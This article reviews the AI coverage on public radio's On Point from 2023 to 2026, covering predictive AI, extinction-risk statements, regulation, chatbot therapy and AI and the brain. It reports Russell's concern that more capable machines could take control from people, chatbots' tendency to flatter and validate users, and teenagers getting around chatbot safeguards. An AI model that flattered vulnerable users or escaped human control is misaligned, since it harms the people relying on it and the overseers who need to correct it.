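# On Point's radio hours on artificial intelligence since 2023

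## What is On Point, and how has it covered AI since 2023?

On Point is a weekday talk program on American public radio. WBUR, a public station in Boston, produces it, and American Public Media distributes it nationally. Each broadcast spends an hour on one subject, mostly in conversation with invited experts, and the subjects range from foreign wars to insomnia. WBUR says more than 350 stations carry the program. In July 2020 the figure was 285, according to *WBUR’s ‘On Point’ will drop calls, move to one-hour broadcast* in Current, a public-broadcasting trade publication.

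Meghna Chakrabarti hosts and edits the program. According to American Public Media, she has degrees in civil and environmental engineering, a Harvard master's in environmental science and risk management, and an MBA. In November 2024 she admitted to listeners that she had "a natural pessimism" about the extreme promises people make early in the life of a technology. Eight months later, in WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025), she told the business professor Ethan Mollick that she broadly shared his cautious optimism about AI.

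Other WBUR journalists sometimes host in Chakrabarti's place. Deborah Becker hosted the hour "How to make AI work for us" on 30 March 2026. She probably also hosted an April 2025 hour with the philosopher Christopher DiCarlo, since *Ask the ethicist* (Currier, 2025) reproduces a byline with her name. Chakrabarti's position seems not to have changed in 2026, as WBUR's episode list still called the podcast *On Point with Meghna Chakrabarti* in late May.

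Without station breaks, an On Point "hour" runs to about 47 minutes on air, and podcast editions can be shorter. On Point's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong*, an hour with Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, lasts 46 minutes and 53 seconds in its first podcast listing and 31 minutes and 20 seconds in its second release (2025). Stations may broadcast the program at any time between 10 a.m. and midnight Eastern time. The schedule that WBUR (2025) announced in January moved it to 11 a.m. on WBUR.

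### How listeners take part

On Point was a call-in show until 2020, and people often still call it one. On 5 October of that year, its station, WBUR, cut the program from two hours to one and stopped taking live calls. WBUR (2020) announced it as "no longer a live call-in show". Margaret Low, the station's chief executive, told Current that money was not the reason. The same number of people would make one hour instead of two, and WBUR wanted to set On Point apart from 1A, a live call-in program from Washington that aired at the same time.

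Listeners now send messages. In *An Announcement From On Point* (2020), WBUR offers a voicemail line, voice memos and email, and asks callers to leave their full name, home town and telephone number so that staff can follow up. Producers ask questions on social media or on air, and people record their answers. In a November 2022 letter from American Public Media (2022), two months before the first of the AI hours below, the program's executive producer, Jonathan Dyer, told stations about a new phone app for recording listeners' stories. For the hour on AI regulation in spring 2023, the staff asked listeners how AI appeared in their workplaces and lives, and what guardrails (the program's usual word for rules or technical limits) they might want. WBUR's *Point taken* prints some of the replies.

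Low argued that the new method brought in a more meaningful mix of people from around the country than live calls had. That may be true, and a message from a named person in Maine or Florida often has more detail than a hurried call. But a listener who sends a recording cannot respond to a guest's answer. Producers also choose which messages to air, so the listeners in these hours are not a representative sample of the public, or even of the program's own audience.

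WBUR uses Descript, an AI transcription tool, to make the first draft of each transcript, which a producer then corrects, but errors can remain on the published pages. For example, the product's name repeatedly appears as "ChatGBT" in the highlights from the January 2023 hour on ChatGPT, published in New England Public Media's *How AI chatbots are changing how we write and who we trust*.

### The hours on AI

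The program covered AI before ChatGPT existed. Chakrabarti and the senior editor Dorey Scheimer made "Smarter Health", a four-part series on AI in American medicine that aired in May and June 2022, as Blum recounts in *How Boston Public Radio reporters tackled artificial intelligence in health care*.

The table below lists the main AI hours since then. Most of the dates from October 2025 to March 2026 are podcast publication dates from MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast On Point with Meghna Chakrabarti*. The date of the "Brainwaves" episode, the third in that series, comes from Georgia Tech (2026).

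| Date | Title or subject | Main guests and notes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2023 | "How AI chatbots are changing how we write and who we trust" | Sarah Myers West, AI Now Institute; Gary N. Smith, Pomona College |
| 1 May 2023 | Whether AI can be regulated | With listener messages |
| 12 September 2023 | Universal basic income | A regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work |
| 20 May 2024 | AI and work | David Autor, economist at MIT |
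| 27 November 2024 | "The big promises — and hidden challenges — of AI" | Arvind Narayanan, Princeton University |
| By 12 January 2025 | "The 'Godfather of AI' says we can't afford to get it wrong" | Geoffrey Hinton; released again as a podcast on 29 December 2025 |
| 25 April 2025 | "Ask the ethicist: How to create guardrails for the AI age" | Christopher DiCarlo, University of Toronto |
| 25 July 2025 | "Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?" | Ethan Mollick, Wharton School |
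| 20 August 2025 | Therapy by chatbot | People who turn to chatbots for counseling |
| 31 October 2025 | "What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?" | Prompted by Guillermo del Toro's film |
| 19 November 2025 | "How JPMorgan's embrace of AI could change banking for us all" | The bank's plan to run fully on AI |
| 28 November 2025 | "How AI is changing the music business" | Songs whose makers neither play nor sing |
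| 1 December 2025 | "What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI" | Stanford's compulsory AI training for medical students |
| 11 February 2026 | "Brainwaves: Is AI actually thinking?" | Anna Ivanova, psychologist at Georgia Tech |
| 30 March 2026 | "How to make AI work for us" | Deborah Becker hosting |
| 20 May 2026 | "The small Utah county fighting a massive data center" | A dispute over a 40,000-acre site |

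This catalogue is incomplete, probably by a wide margin. MyPodcastData has an entry for every weekday from 27 October to 12 December 2025, and four of those 35 hours were about AI. At that rate, a year would include about thirty hours on AI, though autumn 2025 may have been unusually heavy. The missing hours are most likely to be from 2023 and 2024.

Even so, the subjects have become more specific over time. Episodes in 2023 covered what a chatbot is and whether anyone could regulate it. By late 2025, the program was covering AI in one industry at a time, including banking, music and medicine, and in May 2026 it covered the land that data centers are built on.

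The hour with Narayanan is a good example of how On Point builds a broadcast, and much of it concerns a kind of AI that the chatbot hours leave out. WBUR's *The big promises — and hidden challenges — of AI* (2024) opens with promotional clips from two companies that sell AI for hiring. The chief executive of HireVue promises consistent, fair video interviews. A co-founder of Braintrust describes software that might pick 93 of 400 applicants and then interview all 93 itself. Chakrabarti introduces Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, only after these clips.

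Narayanan had come to the subject five years earlier, through products that claimed to read a job candidate's personality from body language in a 30-second video, perhaps about hobbies. He found no evidence that this could work and called such products "elaborate random number generators". Chakrabarti asked whether a system that learns from biased managers' past decisions might make the bias worse. He agreed that it might, but said companies can adjust a system so that, for instance, the people it selects match the applicants by gender. Such bias is easy to remove even when the selections are random. He complained that the companies may have replaced a biased process with an arbitrary one, and said they ought to disclose this.

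His broader criticism was of predictive AI, which forecasts people's behavior to inform decisions about them. American courts, for example, use risk scores to help decide who waits for trial in jail. Narayanan said that these scores are only slightly more accurate than chance, and that they are based on arrests because nobody can observe who commits crimes. He argued that they therefore replace the biases of judges with "the biases of policing", and he wanted courts to stop using them.

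Narayanan contrasted this with Flint, Michigan, where researchers built a model to predict which houses have lead pipes, so that a city short of money could dig in the right places. That model is much more accurate. Narayanan said this is because it reconstructs a lost record of pipes laid decades ago, rather than predicting the future. Flint also had to choose where to dig first, whereas a court system has other ways to reduce its need for bail.

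His argument relies more on that last point than on the accuracy figures. He accepted that banks must score borrowers because they have no better option, even though a default may follow a job loss that no one could have predicted. He also would not condemn the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps social workers in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate. He thought its builders had done about as well as anyone could. He was troubled most by the system around it, in which a high score can end with a child in foster care. Chakrabarti added that the Justice Department had begun investigating the tool by 2023.

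She also wanted to make clear that her guest was not "one of those Chicken Little types". He replied that he certainly was not, and that the risk he had in mind was automated hiring and criminal justice, not robots killing people. That put him on one side of an argument that two public documents had brought to a mass audience in the spring of 2023.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

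The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. WBUR told its audience that "thousands of AI developers" had called for a pause on AI development, which was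 imprecise because many signatories did not develop AI and the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did the heads of the three leading AI companies of the time: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

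None of those three executives had signed the pause letter, and its wording largely explains why. The letter demanded that the companies themselves pause, with a minimum length and a named threshold. It also covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. The statement dealt only with extinction and prescribed nothing, so a chief executive could sign it and continue training larger models. A person could also reasonably accept one and refuse the other, and Hinton signed only the statement. On Point's regulation hour aired on 1 May 2023, after the letter was published but before the companies' leaders signed the statement on extinction.

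## What did guests and listeners say about extinction risk and regulation?

For the regulation hour, On Point interviewed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had signed the pause letter. He said that "our entire civilization is the result of our intelligence", according to *Can AI can be regulated?*, a notice from CITRIS, a University of California research institute. He therefore worried about machines "more powerful than human beings".

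The reasoning is that people control the planet through intelligence rather than strength, so a more intelligent machine could take that control away. It could do so without being conscious or hating anyone. Twelve weeks later, Russell raised the same worry before a Senate subcommittee. In his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he said his research over the past decade had been about how people can keep power "forever" over entities that will eventually become more powerful than they are.

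Intelligence might not give a computer program power, since it has no hands, money or soldiers of its own, but people can give it those things. In March 2026 another guest explained on the show how the American military had built a language model into its software for planning operations.

Russell's more immediate worry was persuasion. He said a chatbot could already adapt to one person, changing its tactics according to that person's responses and reservations. He found it "creepy" for companies to use this to talk people into buying a car or a computer, but thought it dangerous when someone uses it for propaganda or disinformation.

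Russell said that people who read the letter as a ban on AI research had misunderstood it. In remarks the World Economic Forum (2025) published, he argued that AI was moving very fast and governments tend to move very slowly, so a pause on still more powerful models would let regulation catch up. Six months is a short time to pass a law, though, and the letter mainly asked for shared safety rules.

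### Three listener messages

The listeners whose messages WBUR published on 5 May 2023 wrote about other subjects. Jennifer Lapham of Orrington, Maine, had noticed how much of the discussion was about AI's destructive capacity. She asked whether anyone was using AI to preserve languages that few people still speak, which she did not want to call "dying languages".

Bruce Kaplan, a musician and graphic designer in Richmond, California, used Midjourney, which generates images from written descriptions, to make a music festival poster. He asked it for imaginary bands of animals and thought the results were astoundingly good. He estimated that not hiring an illustrator saved him about $1,000 in fees and ten days of work. He also found the technology "kind of terrifying". He was nervous about what "nefarious people" would do with it and doubted that the government would regulate it in time.

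Amanda Elend, who teaches a writing class in Clearwater, Florida, asked ChatGPT to imitate the novelist Toni Morrison for a lesson on voice. It produced a few lines about a woman who wakes to birdsong, yawns, and finds she cannot speak. Elend said everyone could tell it was not Morrison, but it had some of Morrison's characteristics, which made it a perfect illustration for her class and also "a little concerning".

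None of the three mentioned extinction. Kaplan came closest, but he feared people misusing AI rather than AI itself. Three selected messages don't represent the audience, and a question about workplaces and daily life was unlikely to prompt answers about the end of humanity. The date also matters, because Fortune (2026) describes AI in May 2023 as "mostly a story of astonishment", with no meaningful public backlash and no political fight over data centers.

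### Geoffrey Hinton's warning

Hinton left Google that same month, and according to Fortune, his warnings then had to succeed entirely on their merits. By the time he appeared on On Point in January 2025, he had won a Nobel Prize. The show introduced him as one of the world's biggest minds in artificial intelligence, offered listeners his view of where AI is headed, and put his warning that "we can't afford to get it wrong" in the title.

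That warning describes the stakes but gives no probability or date. Someone who thought disaster unlikely could still accept it, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. Taken literally, it implies that governments must regulate AI before a mistake happens, because the mistake could be permanent. Five months before On Point released the hour again on 29 December 2025, another guest had recommended an approach much closer to waiting.

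### Ethan Mollick and the smaller choices

Mollick was the guest on 25 July 2025. Chakrabarti began the hour by asking whether AI will take people's jobs, privacy or ability to think independently, and whether it will "just take over". Mollick wanted people to dwell less on these questions, but Chakrabarti defended them, saying that asking them is human nature, as inventing is, and that AI was bringing change much faster than the printing press or the internal combustion engine had. In her paraphrase, Mollick's answer was to calm down, because people still have human agency, meaning the power to choose how they use AI.

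Mollick called existential risk "very real," according to WBUR's transcript. He said that some very serious people worried about AI murdering everyone, while others expected it to cure all disease. He did not know who was right, but thought the danger worth some worry. He complained that the argument obscures decisions that companies, policymakers and individuals can already make about how companies and advertisers use AI and what behavior society should discourage.

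Mollick offered his own writing as an example. He writes the first draft himself, without even asking AI for an outline, because moving paragraphs around is how he works out what he thinks. He then uses AI as an editor, and might ask it for thirty versions of a sentence that isn't working, or ask it to pretend to be a naive reader and point out what is confusing.

Chakrabarti brought up two studies that Mollick had cited in his newsletter. One found that well-prompted AI tutoring produced better results than active classroom teaching in a large Harvard physics class. The other, from Malaysia, found that students learned even more when they used AI with a teacher's guidance. Mollick said AI could give students the individual attention he cannot give a class of hundreds. But he added that people who only ask it for answers learn nothing and believe they have learned.

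She then objected that people like to fall into "a low-energy state". She said AI has made writing so easy that they would have to overcome their own laziness to use it his way. Mollick answered that people rarely think about which processes matter to them. Companies quickly start using AI for performance reviews, for instance, and he asked what a review is worth when no human has written it. He suggested that if a task doesn't need a person, perhaps it doesn't need to be done at all.

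That question does not answer her objection, though it is a good one for an employer. His own evidence supports her objection, because people who wrongly believe they are learning have no reason to change their habits. He had also said that writing clarifies his thinking, and Chakrabarti asked why essays would not do the same for students. He replied that writing is thinking for him but not necessarily for everyone, and that there is little research on what essays teach.

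Mollick worried most about critics who refuse to use AI, because he thought using it was the only way to learn what it does well and badly. He said that teachers who do not use AI are doubtful about it, and that those who start using it come to like it. He cited a study by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation in which teachers who used AI saved six hours a week. Teachers who already like AI are also more likely to use it, so a difference in opinion between users and non-users would not by itself show that trying it changes minds.

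### A live test of ChatGPT

He suggested that Chakrabarti use AI for everything involved in preparing a show, including the questions. She balked at using it for the questions, asking how a system that processes a lot of data and "spits it out" could suggest what her own curiosity should pursue. He told her about a Harvard quantum physicist who got all his best ideas from AI when it was bad at quantum physics but good at asking him questions.

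The host opened ChatGPT on air while interviewing Mollick. She began by typing that she hosted a public affairs program, and Mollick said ChatGPT probably knew who she was. She then gave her name, said she was interviewing him, and asked what questions to ask him. Its first suggestion was about the key drivers of successful innovation, and she said, "I guess that's an okay question."

Mollick called the questions "milquetoast", but he also found fault with Chakrabarti's request. She had not mentioned that the interview was about AI, so ChatGPT had probably drawn on his long record of research on innovation. He advised telling it to read his latest work and complaining that the questions were boring, as one might to an intern. Chakrabarti did not try again because she did not want to spend the rest of the interview typing, so listeners did not hear whether a better request would have helped.

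Chakrabarti raised a better objection after a second demonstration. Mollick had used a tool from the company ElevenLabs to clone his voice from a 30-second recording, and he made the copy introduce him, chuckle ominously and try to sing opera. The first version didn't entirely convince Chakrabarti, but the last one charmed her, and she noticed that her skepticism had gone. She then pointed out that anyone could use the "zillions of hours" of her own voice online to make her say things she never said. She thought most people's worry was "the absence of agency itself".

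He agreed with her. Learning to use AI does not stop someone else from copying your voice, and he said laws and other systems would have to change to discourage it. In the meantime, he recommended a family password, in case a caller who sounds like a relative claims to be in jail and asks for bail money.

Mollick also had evidence on Russell's worry about persuasion. In controlled experiments, a three-round conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, by 20 percent as he remembered it, and the effect was still there two months later. The researchers had suspected a persuasion trick, but found that the model worked by taking people's concerns seriously and answering with evidence. This explanation is more hopeful than Russell's example of a machine adjusting its sales tactics. But Mollick accepted that if a short conversation can change a deeply held belief, it could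 also spread disinformation.

### Should rules come before the harm?

On regulation, Mollick wanted experts to respond quickly to problems as they emerge, because nobody can list all the risks in advance. He compared AI to electricity, which governments did not necessarily regulate when people first generated it, though they now regulate its uses. The Trump administration had released its AI Action Plan that week. Mollick admired the parts about assessing AI, controlling it and getting it to explain its decisions, but wondered who would carry them out, and how fast, in a shrinking government.

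The electricity comparison works well for voice cloning, where a victim can complain and a legislature can respond, but badly for the irreversible loss of control that Russell feared. Mollick's point about unforeseeable risks still counts against the pause letter, because experts writing rules for six months could only have covered the dangers they already knew about.

Individual choice has even less influence on what laboratories build. A person who has learned to push back on ChatGPT still has no say in whether OpenAI trains a more powerful model. At the end of the hour, Chakrabarti suggested that a public that understands these tools could tell companies "we don't want you to make this development", though she thought that was a long way off. The public would also need some way to make companies listen, such as a law, a lawsuit or a loss of customers.

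### When a company sets the limits

WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026), which aired on 2 March, covered a dispute over two conditions that Anthropic had placed on military use of its model Claude. The military could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or in weapons that attack without human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected the conditions and ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. A day later, according to reports that Chakrabarti cited, the military used Anthropic's AI in its strikes on Iran.

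Steven Levy of WIRED magazine said the designation, read narrowly, could stop other companies from putting Claude into products they sell to the military. President Trump seemed to want to bar the government from doing business with any company that dealt with Anthropic at all. Levy thought this broader ban could put Anthropic out of business, because nearly every large corporation has government contracts.

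Chakrabarti asked why the Pentagon would reject the surveillance condition if the law already forbids it to surveil Americans at home. Her other guest, Heather Roff, was the main author of the Defense Department's 2020 principles for ethical AI. Roff said that the courts, Congress and the White House would have to settle that question, and that the law and the way people use a tool can differ. In a recorded clip, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that recording conversations in public places is legal, but that the government could not today record them all and make sense of them. With AI, he said, it could transcribe them and map the political views of a hundred million people. So a law that was adequate when surveillance took enormous labor may protect people much less now.

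Roff was less impressed by Anthropic's condition on weapons. She knew of no military that wanted a system that launches itself and decides to go to war. Weapons that select and attack a target without further human intervention already exist, and Pentagon policy requires special approvals for them but does not ban them. She found it "really unclear" where Anthropic drew the line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei justified the condition by saying that current AI is nowhere near reliable enough.

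Chakrabarti asked Roff about the argument that China will build such weapons anyway, so America must not restrict itself. The reply was that this is "a red herring" and that people want to be responsible until it becomes hard. The transcript attributes the reply to Chakrabarti, but it is evidently Roff's.

Eight weeks later, On Point interviewed Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump White House who had written its AI policy. In *Why America isn't ready for the AI revolution* (2026), Ball called the administration's strong-arming of technology companies a foundational threat to the nation.

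### Where US regulation stands

Alarm about AI was slowly growing in Washington by September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was calling senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. Hinton addressed that briefing on 16 September. A week later he was on public radio again, on Here & Now (KUAR, *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed*, 2026). Axios also noted that lost work, electricity costs and new data centers had been making AI less popular with Americans well before most of them heard talk of extinction.

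The White House chose voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the accord covers a much wider subject than Sanders's ban. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

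Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none was law by 4 December 2026, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, the opposite of what Mollick prefers, which is to react to problems as they appear.

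The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which makes it the closest of the three proposals to the pause letter. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

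## What did the program tell listeners about chatbots and how to use them?

On 10 January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, On Point spent an hour on what the chatbot was and how it worked. WBUR addressed its listeners mainly as readers, asking whether ChatGPT would change how much they could trust what they read or heard, and who had written it.

In the highlights WBUR published, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, began by explaining AI in general. She said the field is almost 80 years old and its name has meant very different things. By 2023, she said, it mostly meant technologies that need enormous amounts of data and a lot of computing power to process it, not anything like a real copy of human intelligence.

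West said ChatGPT is a large language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text. That text came mostly from the internet, including Wikipedia and Reddit, and she said ChatGPT was "not going to know anything that a human hasn't written" somewhere online. In training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. People then spend many hours (West guessed hundreds or thousands) teaching it to give replies that feel like conversation. As a teenager, West had played with SmarterChild, a chatbot on AOL Instant Messenger, and she saw ChatGPT as a descendant with far more data.

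Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College who wrote *The AI Delusion*, saw only one benefit in chatbots, entertainment. He said ChatGPT could write a Shakespearean ode to dirty socks, but he could not see why else anyone would want unreliable prose. He weighed that benefit against the electricity and water chatbots use and the very smart people working on them who could be doing something far more useful. He also expected a bubble, with dozens or hundreds of startups promising things that language models cannot do, because the models "can't tell truth from falsity".

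Daniel Herman, who teaches high school English in Berkeley, California, had already found another use. He put a messy eight-sentence paragraph from a student's draft into ChatGPT, which kept the student's words and made them clearer. This doesn't depend on the model getting facts right, because the student supplies the content. Mollick's later habit of writing first and letting AI edit works for the same reason. We can't tell from Herman's example whether the student learned to write a better paragraph.

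Sergey Shykevich, who manages a threat intelligence group at the security company Check Point, said criminals in the hacking communities his company monitors were already using ChatGPT and sharing what they knew about it.

West also advised listeners to watch the EU AI Act, which European lawmakers were still negotiating. A major dispute was whether the act should cover general-purpose systems such as the model behind ChatGPT. If it did, their makers would have to meet basic requirements on cybersecurity, risk management, transparency and accuracy. The EU adopted the law in 2024, and it does cover general-purpose systems.

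### Two claims from 2023, tested in 2026

West's claim about what a chatbot can know fairly described ChatGPT at the time, but it has not held up for later chatbots. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had written that proof before, on the internet or anywhere else. Alpöge had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and a library for it, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge had guided the approach, but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz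 reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

It was a mistake to infer that what a model can know is limited because its training text came from people. A model can combine the patterns it has learned in ways no writer has, and Smith's ode to dirty socks was already a small example. For a new combination to count as knowledge, there must also be a way to find out whether it is right. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a formal proof. AI laboratories also now train models on problems with checkable answers, so the models learn from success and failure as well as from human writing.

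Smith asked why anyone would want unreliable prose. The proof also shows that such prose can be very valuable if something reliable checks it, as Lean did when it certified this proof. His complaint about truth and falsity still applies wherever no such checker exists, including for most of what people ask a chatbot about their own lives.

His other objections are about the resources AI uses, and proving a theorem doesn't answer most of them. Data centers use electricity and water regardless of what their models prove, and investors can overpay for a company even if its product does brilliant mathematics. The complaint about wasted talent looks weaker now, since some of those very smart people built a tool that helped settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics. No one knows whether they would have done more good elsewhere.

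### Therapy by chatbot

The experience of Jared, a listener in Colorado Springs, supports the part of Smith's objection that still holds. He had told an AI a great deal about his divorce, and it filled the gaps in his story with things it made up. He sometimes found its instant, affirming replies better than nothing, but he often found using the AI more infuriating than going through a crisis alone. His message aired on 20 August 2025 in WBUR's *Our mental health in the hands of AI*, hosted by Amory Sivertson. Several listeners now described their own conversations with a chatbot, a change in the audience's role since 2023.

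The hour opened with Abhigna Yerabati, a 25-year-old in South Bend, Indiana, who had moved from India and finished a master's degree at Notre Dame. She had friends in both countries but felt lonely, jittery and irritable. In October 2024 she asked ChatGPT to act as her therapist and as the best friend she had never had, and she named it Bhumi. She knew sharing personal information was risky, but thought her data was probably getting out in other ways, so she "might as well get some help". Bhumi would ask her for three things that had gone well that day. By March she had used it for 540 hours, roughly four hours a day, and she credited it with making her healthy again.

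Her reasons were cost and time. She said she would see a therapist in person if she had unlimited money, but a therapist offers an hour or two per session, and she might feel low at two in the morning. She would not give up Bhumi even if she could afford a therapist.

Sivertson said there were too few therapists for the people who need them, and none of her guests disputed it. She also cited Harvard Business Review's finding that therapy and companionship had become the top use of generative AI. That category combines two different things, so the finding doesn't show how many people treat a chatbot as their therapist.

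May, a listener in Columbus, Ohio, made a stronger case for access than the hour's statistics did. The federal government's DOGE cuts had thrown her husband's job into upheaval, and she was distraught enough to call 988, the national crisis line. The person who answered was supportive but mostly sent her links to resources, and she still felt alone. ChatGPT's replies made her feel heard, and over several sessions she began to put things in perspective. She still uses it to stay on track with daily tasks, and she shares her negative emotions with it so she doesn't have to burden her husband or friends.

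### What the psychologists thought people would lose

Maytal Eyal, a psychologist in Austin, Texas, feared that last habit. She accepted that AI would help many people, and she thought it could replace her because it is cheaper, always available and never goes on leave. She was about to take maternity leave, and many of her clients would have to manage without her.

Eyal feared that as people got used to chatbots, their ability to tolerate the discomfort of human relationships would weaken. A chatbot has no needs, forgets nothing and focuses entirely on the user, so a friend or a husband may start to seem like hard work by comparison. Therapists speak of "rupture and repair", in which a client becomes frustrated with the therapist and the two work through it. Eyal said this is often what brings them closer, as it does in a marriage or a friendship.

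This is a forecast, and Eyal offered no study showing that it has begun. A lot depends on what the chatbot replaces. At two in the morning Yerabati probably had nobody else to talk to, so an hour with Bhumi took little away from her friends. May could have talked to her husband. Perhaps he was glad not to have those conversations, but some of what she told ChatGPT was what couples usually tell each other.

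Michael Alcee, a clinical psychologist in Tarrytown, New York, was more enthusiastic. He recognized much of what a good therapist does in Yerabati's story, and he praised her for telling Bhumi to be brutally honest with her. He thought AI was good at suggesting strategies, such as meditation or journaling, and at supporting work that a client had already done with a person. One client had used an AI to turn the journals he wrote at 25 into a podcast, which he played for Alcee. When the client asked whether he was cheating, Alcee told him he wasn't, because the podcast had captured the client's hopes and fears so well.

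Another of Alcee's stories is less reassuring than he seemed to think. A jazz singer he called Beth, who turned out to have obsessive-compulsive disorder, agonized over whether her boyfriend was right for her. Her first therapist quickly recommended exposure and response prevention, in which patients face what they fear without performing their usual rituals. She next used Claude as a therapist, and it explored what her doubts might mean. She then chose Alcee, whose approach resembled Claude's. Alcee himself said the first therapist had offered the evidence-based treatment. The story is evidence only that Beth preferred Claude's kind of conversation, and people do not always prefer the treatment that works.

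Alcee did think a chatbot could be too responsive, and he said "it's never known what it's like to truly suffer". He compared therapy to two jazz musicians improvising, each with music of their own, and thought a chatbot had none to play back. He also saw value in a therapist's mistakes, saying that the mothers of securely attached children misread their children's cues more than half the time.

His point about suffering seems weaker, because a therapist can help with a grief she has never felt. The lack of resistance has more direct consequences. Sivertson pointed out that AI tools tend to agree with their users, while someone in therapy may badly need a person to challenge what they believe about themselves. Eyal wanted developers to make chatbots less flattering, and called constant validation a threat to democracy as well as to mental health. She acknowledged that this is difficult because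 people often want a chatbot to agree with them.

### Safety and rules

Sivertson noted that Alcee's clients could ask him whether a chatbot's advice was any good. People who use only a chatbot don't have that check. Nicole, a listener in Golden, Colorado, who used ChatGPT to write scripts for difficult situations at work and in relationships, similarly thought that someone who had never been to therapy would need a professional to establish the background and make a long-term plan.

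One case discussed in the hour shows how this sensible advice can fail. Sivertson had read a *New York Times* essay by the mother of Sophie, who took her own life at 29. Sophie had confided in a chatbot she called Harry. She also had a human therapist, but she told Harry that she was not being truthful with that therapist. A therapist can check only what a client chooses to reveal, and a client can instead confide in a chatbot that won't pass the information on.

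Alcee said chatbots have safeguards. They remind people that they are not licensed and may direct someone who mentions suicide to a therapist or a crisis line. But people sometimes keep asking questions and the chatbot keeps answering, and teenagers can get around the safeguards. He said adolescents use chatbots for therapy more than any other group.

Vaile Wright, a psychologist who directs health care innovation at the American Psychological Association, expected developers to build better chatbots specifically for mental health, with experts helping to design them, rigorous testing and a human still involved. She said regulators would probably treat them as medical devices. Nothing like that was on the market, she said, and people were using general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Character.AI instead. She saw some benefit in this and thought it very human, since people had earlier turned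 to Google and self-help books. Unlike a self-help book, though, a chatbot can tell a user that he is right in a particular dispute, such as one with his wife.

Earlier that month, Illinois had enacted a law that lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work, but not to make treatment decisions or communicate with clients. It also bars technology companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. Eyal asked what anyone could do about people who take their problems to programs that weren't built for therapy. Bhumi was ordinary ChatGPT with a new name and a paragraph of instructions, so a rule about therapy products would be hard to apply to it.

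That leaves much up to the companies. OpenAI had said that month that ChatGPT would prompt users to take breaks and that it was forming an advisory group with mental health experts. It also admitted that its 4o model had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Eyal welcomed such boundaries but wondered how realistic they were. Break reminders might have shortened some of Yerabati's sessions, but they would not have made Bhumi more likely to disagree with her.

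### Is AI actually thinking?

In February 2026, the program returned to the question of whether there is anyone on the other side of these conversations, which depends partly on what a chatbot is. Nancy Kanwisher, a cognitive neuroscientist at MIT, appeared on 9 February in the first episode of WBUR's *Brainwaves* (2026), a week-long series on the human brain. She told Chakrabarti that AI models "have become our hypotheses of what the brain is doing", an idea she had not expected to take seriously.

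Her first evidence came from vision. Around 2012, programs called convolutional neural networks suddenly became good at naming the objects in photographs. They process an image in layers, and researchers found that the early and middle layers resemble the corresponding stages of vision in the brain.

In the 1990s Kanwisher's laboratory found a small region of the brain that responds strongly to faces and only weakly to objects. She used to end her talks by asking why the brain should need special machinery for faces when it could use the same tissue for everything, a question she thought nobody could answer. Katharina Dobs, then a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory, later trained a network on labeled faces and labeled objects without marking which images were which kind. The network learned to recognize both, and Dobs found that it had formed two separate pathways. Kanwisher concluded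 that separate machinery is an efficient solution, whether it arises through evolution or training.

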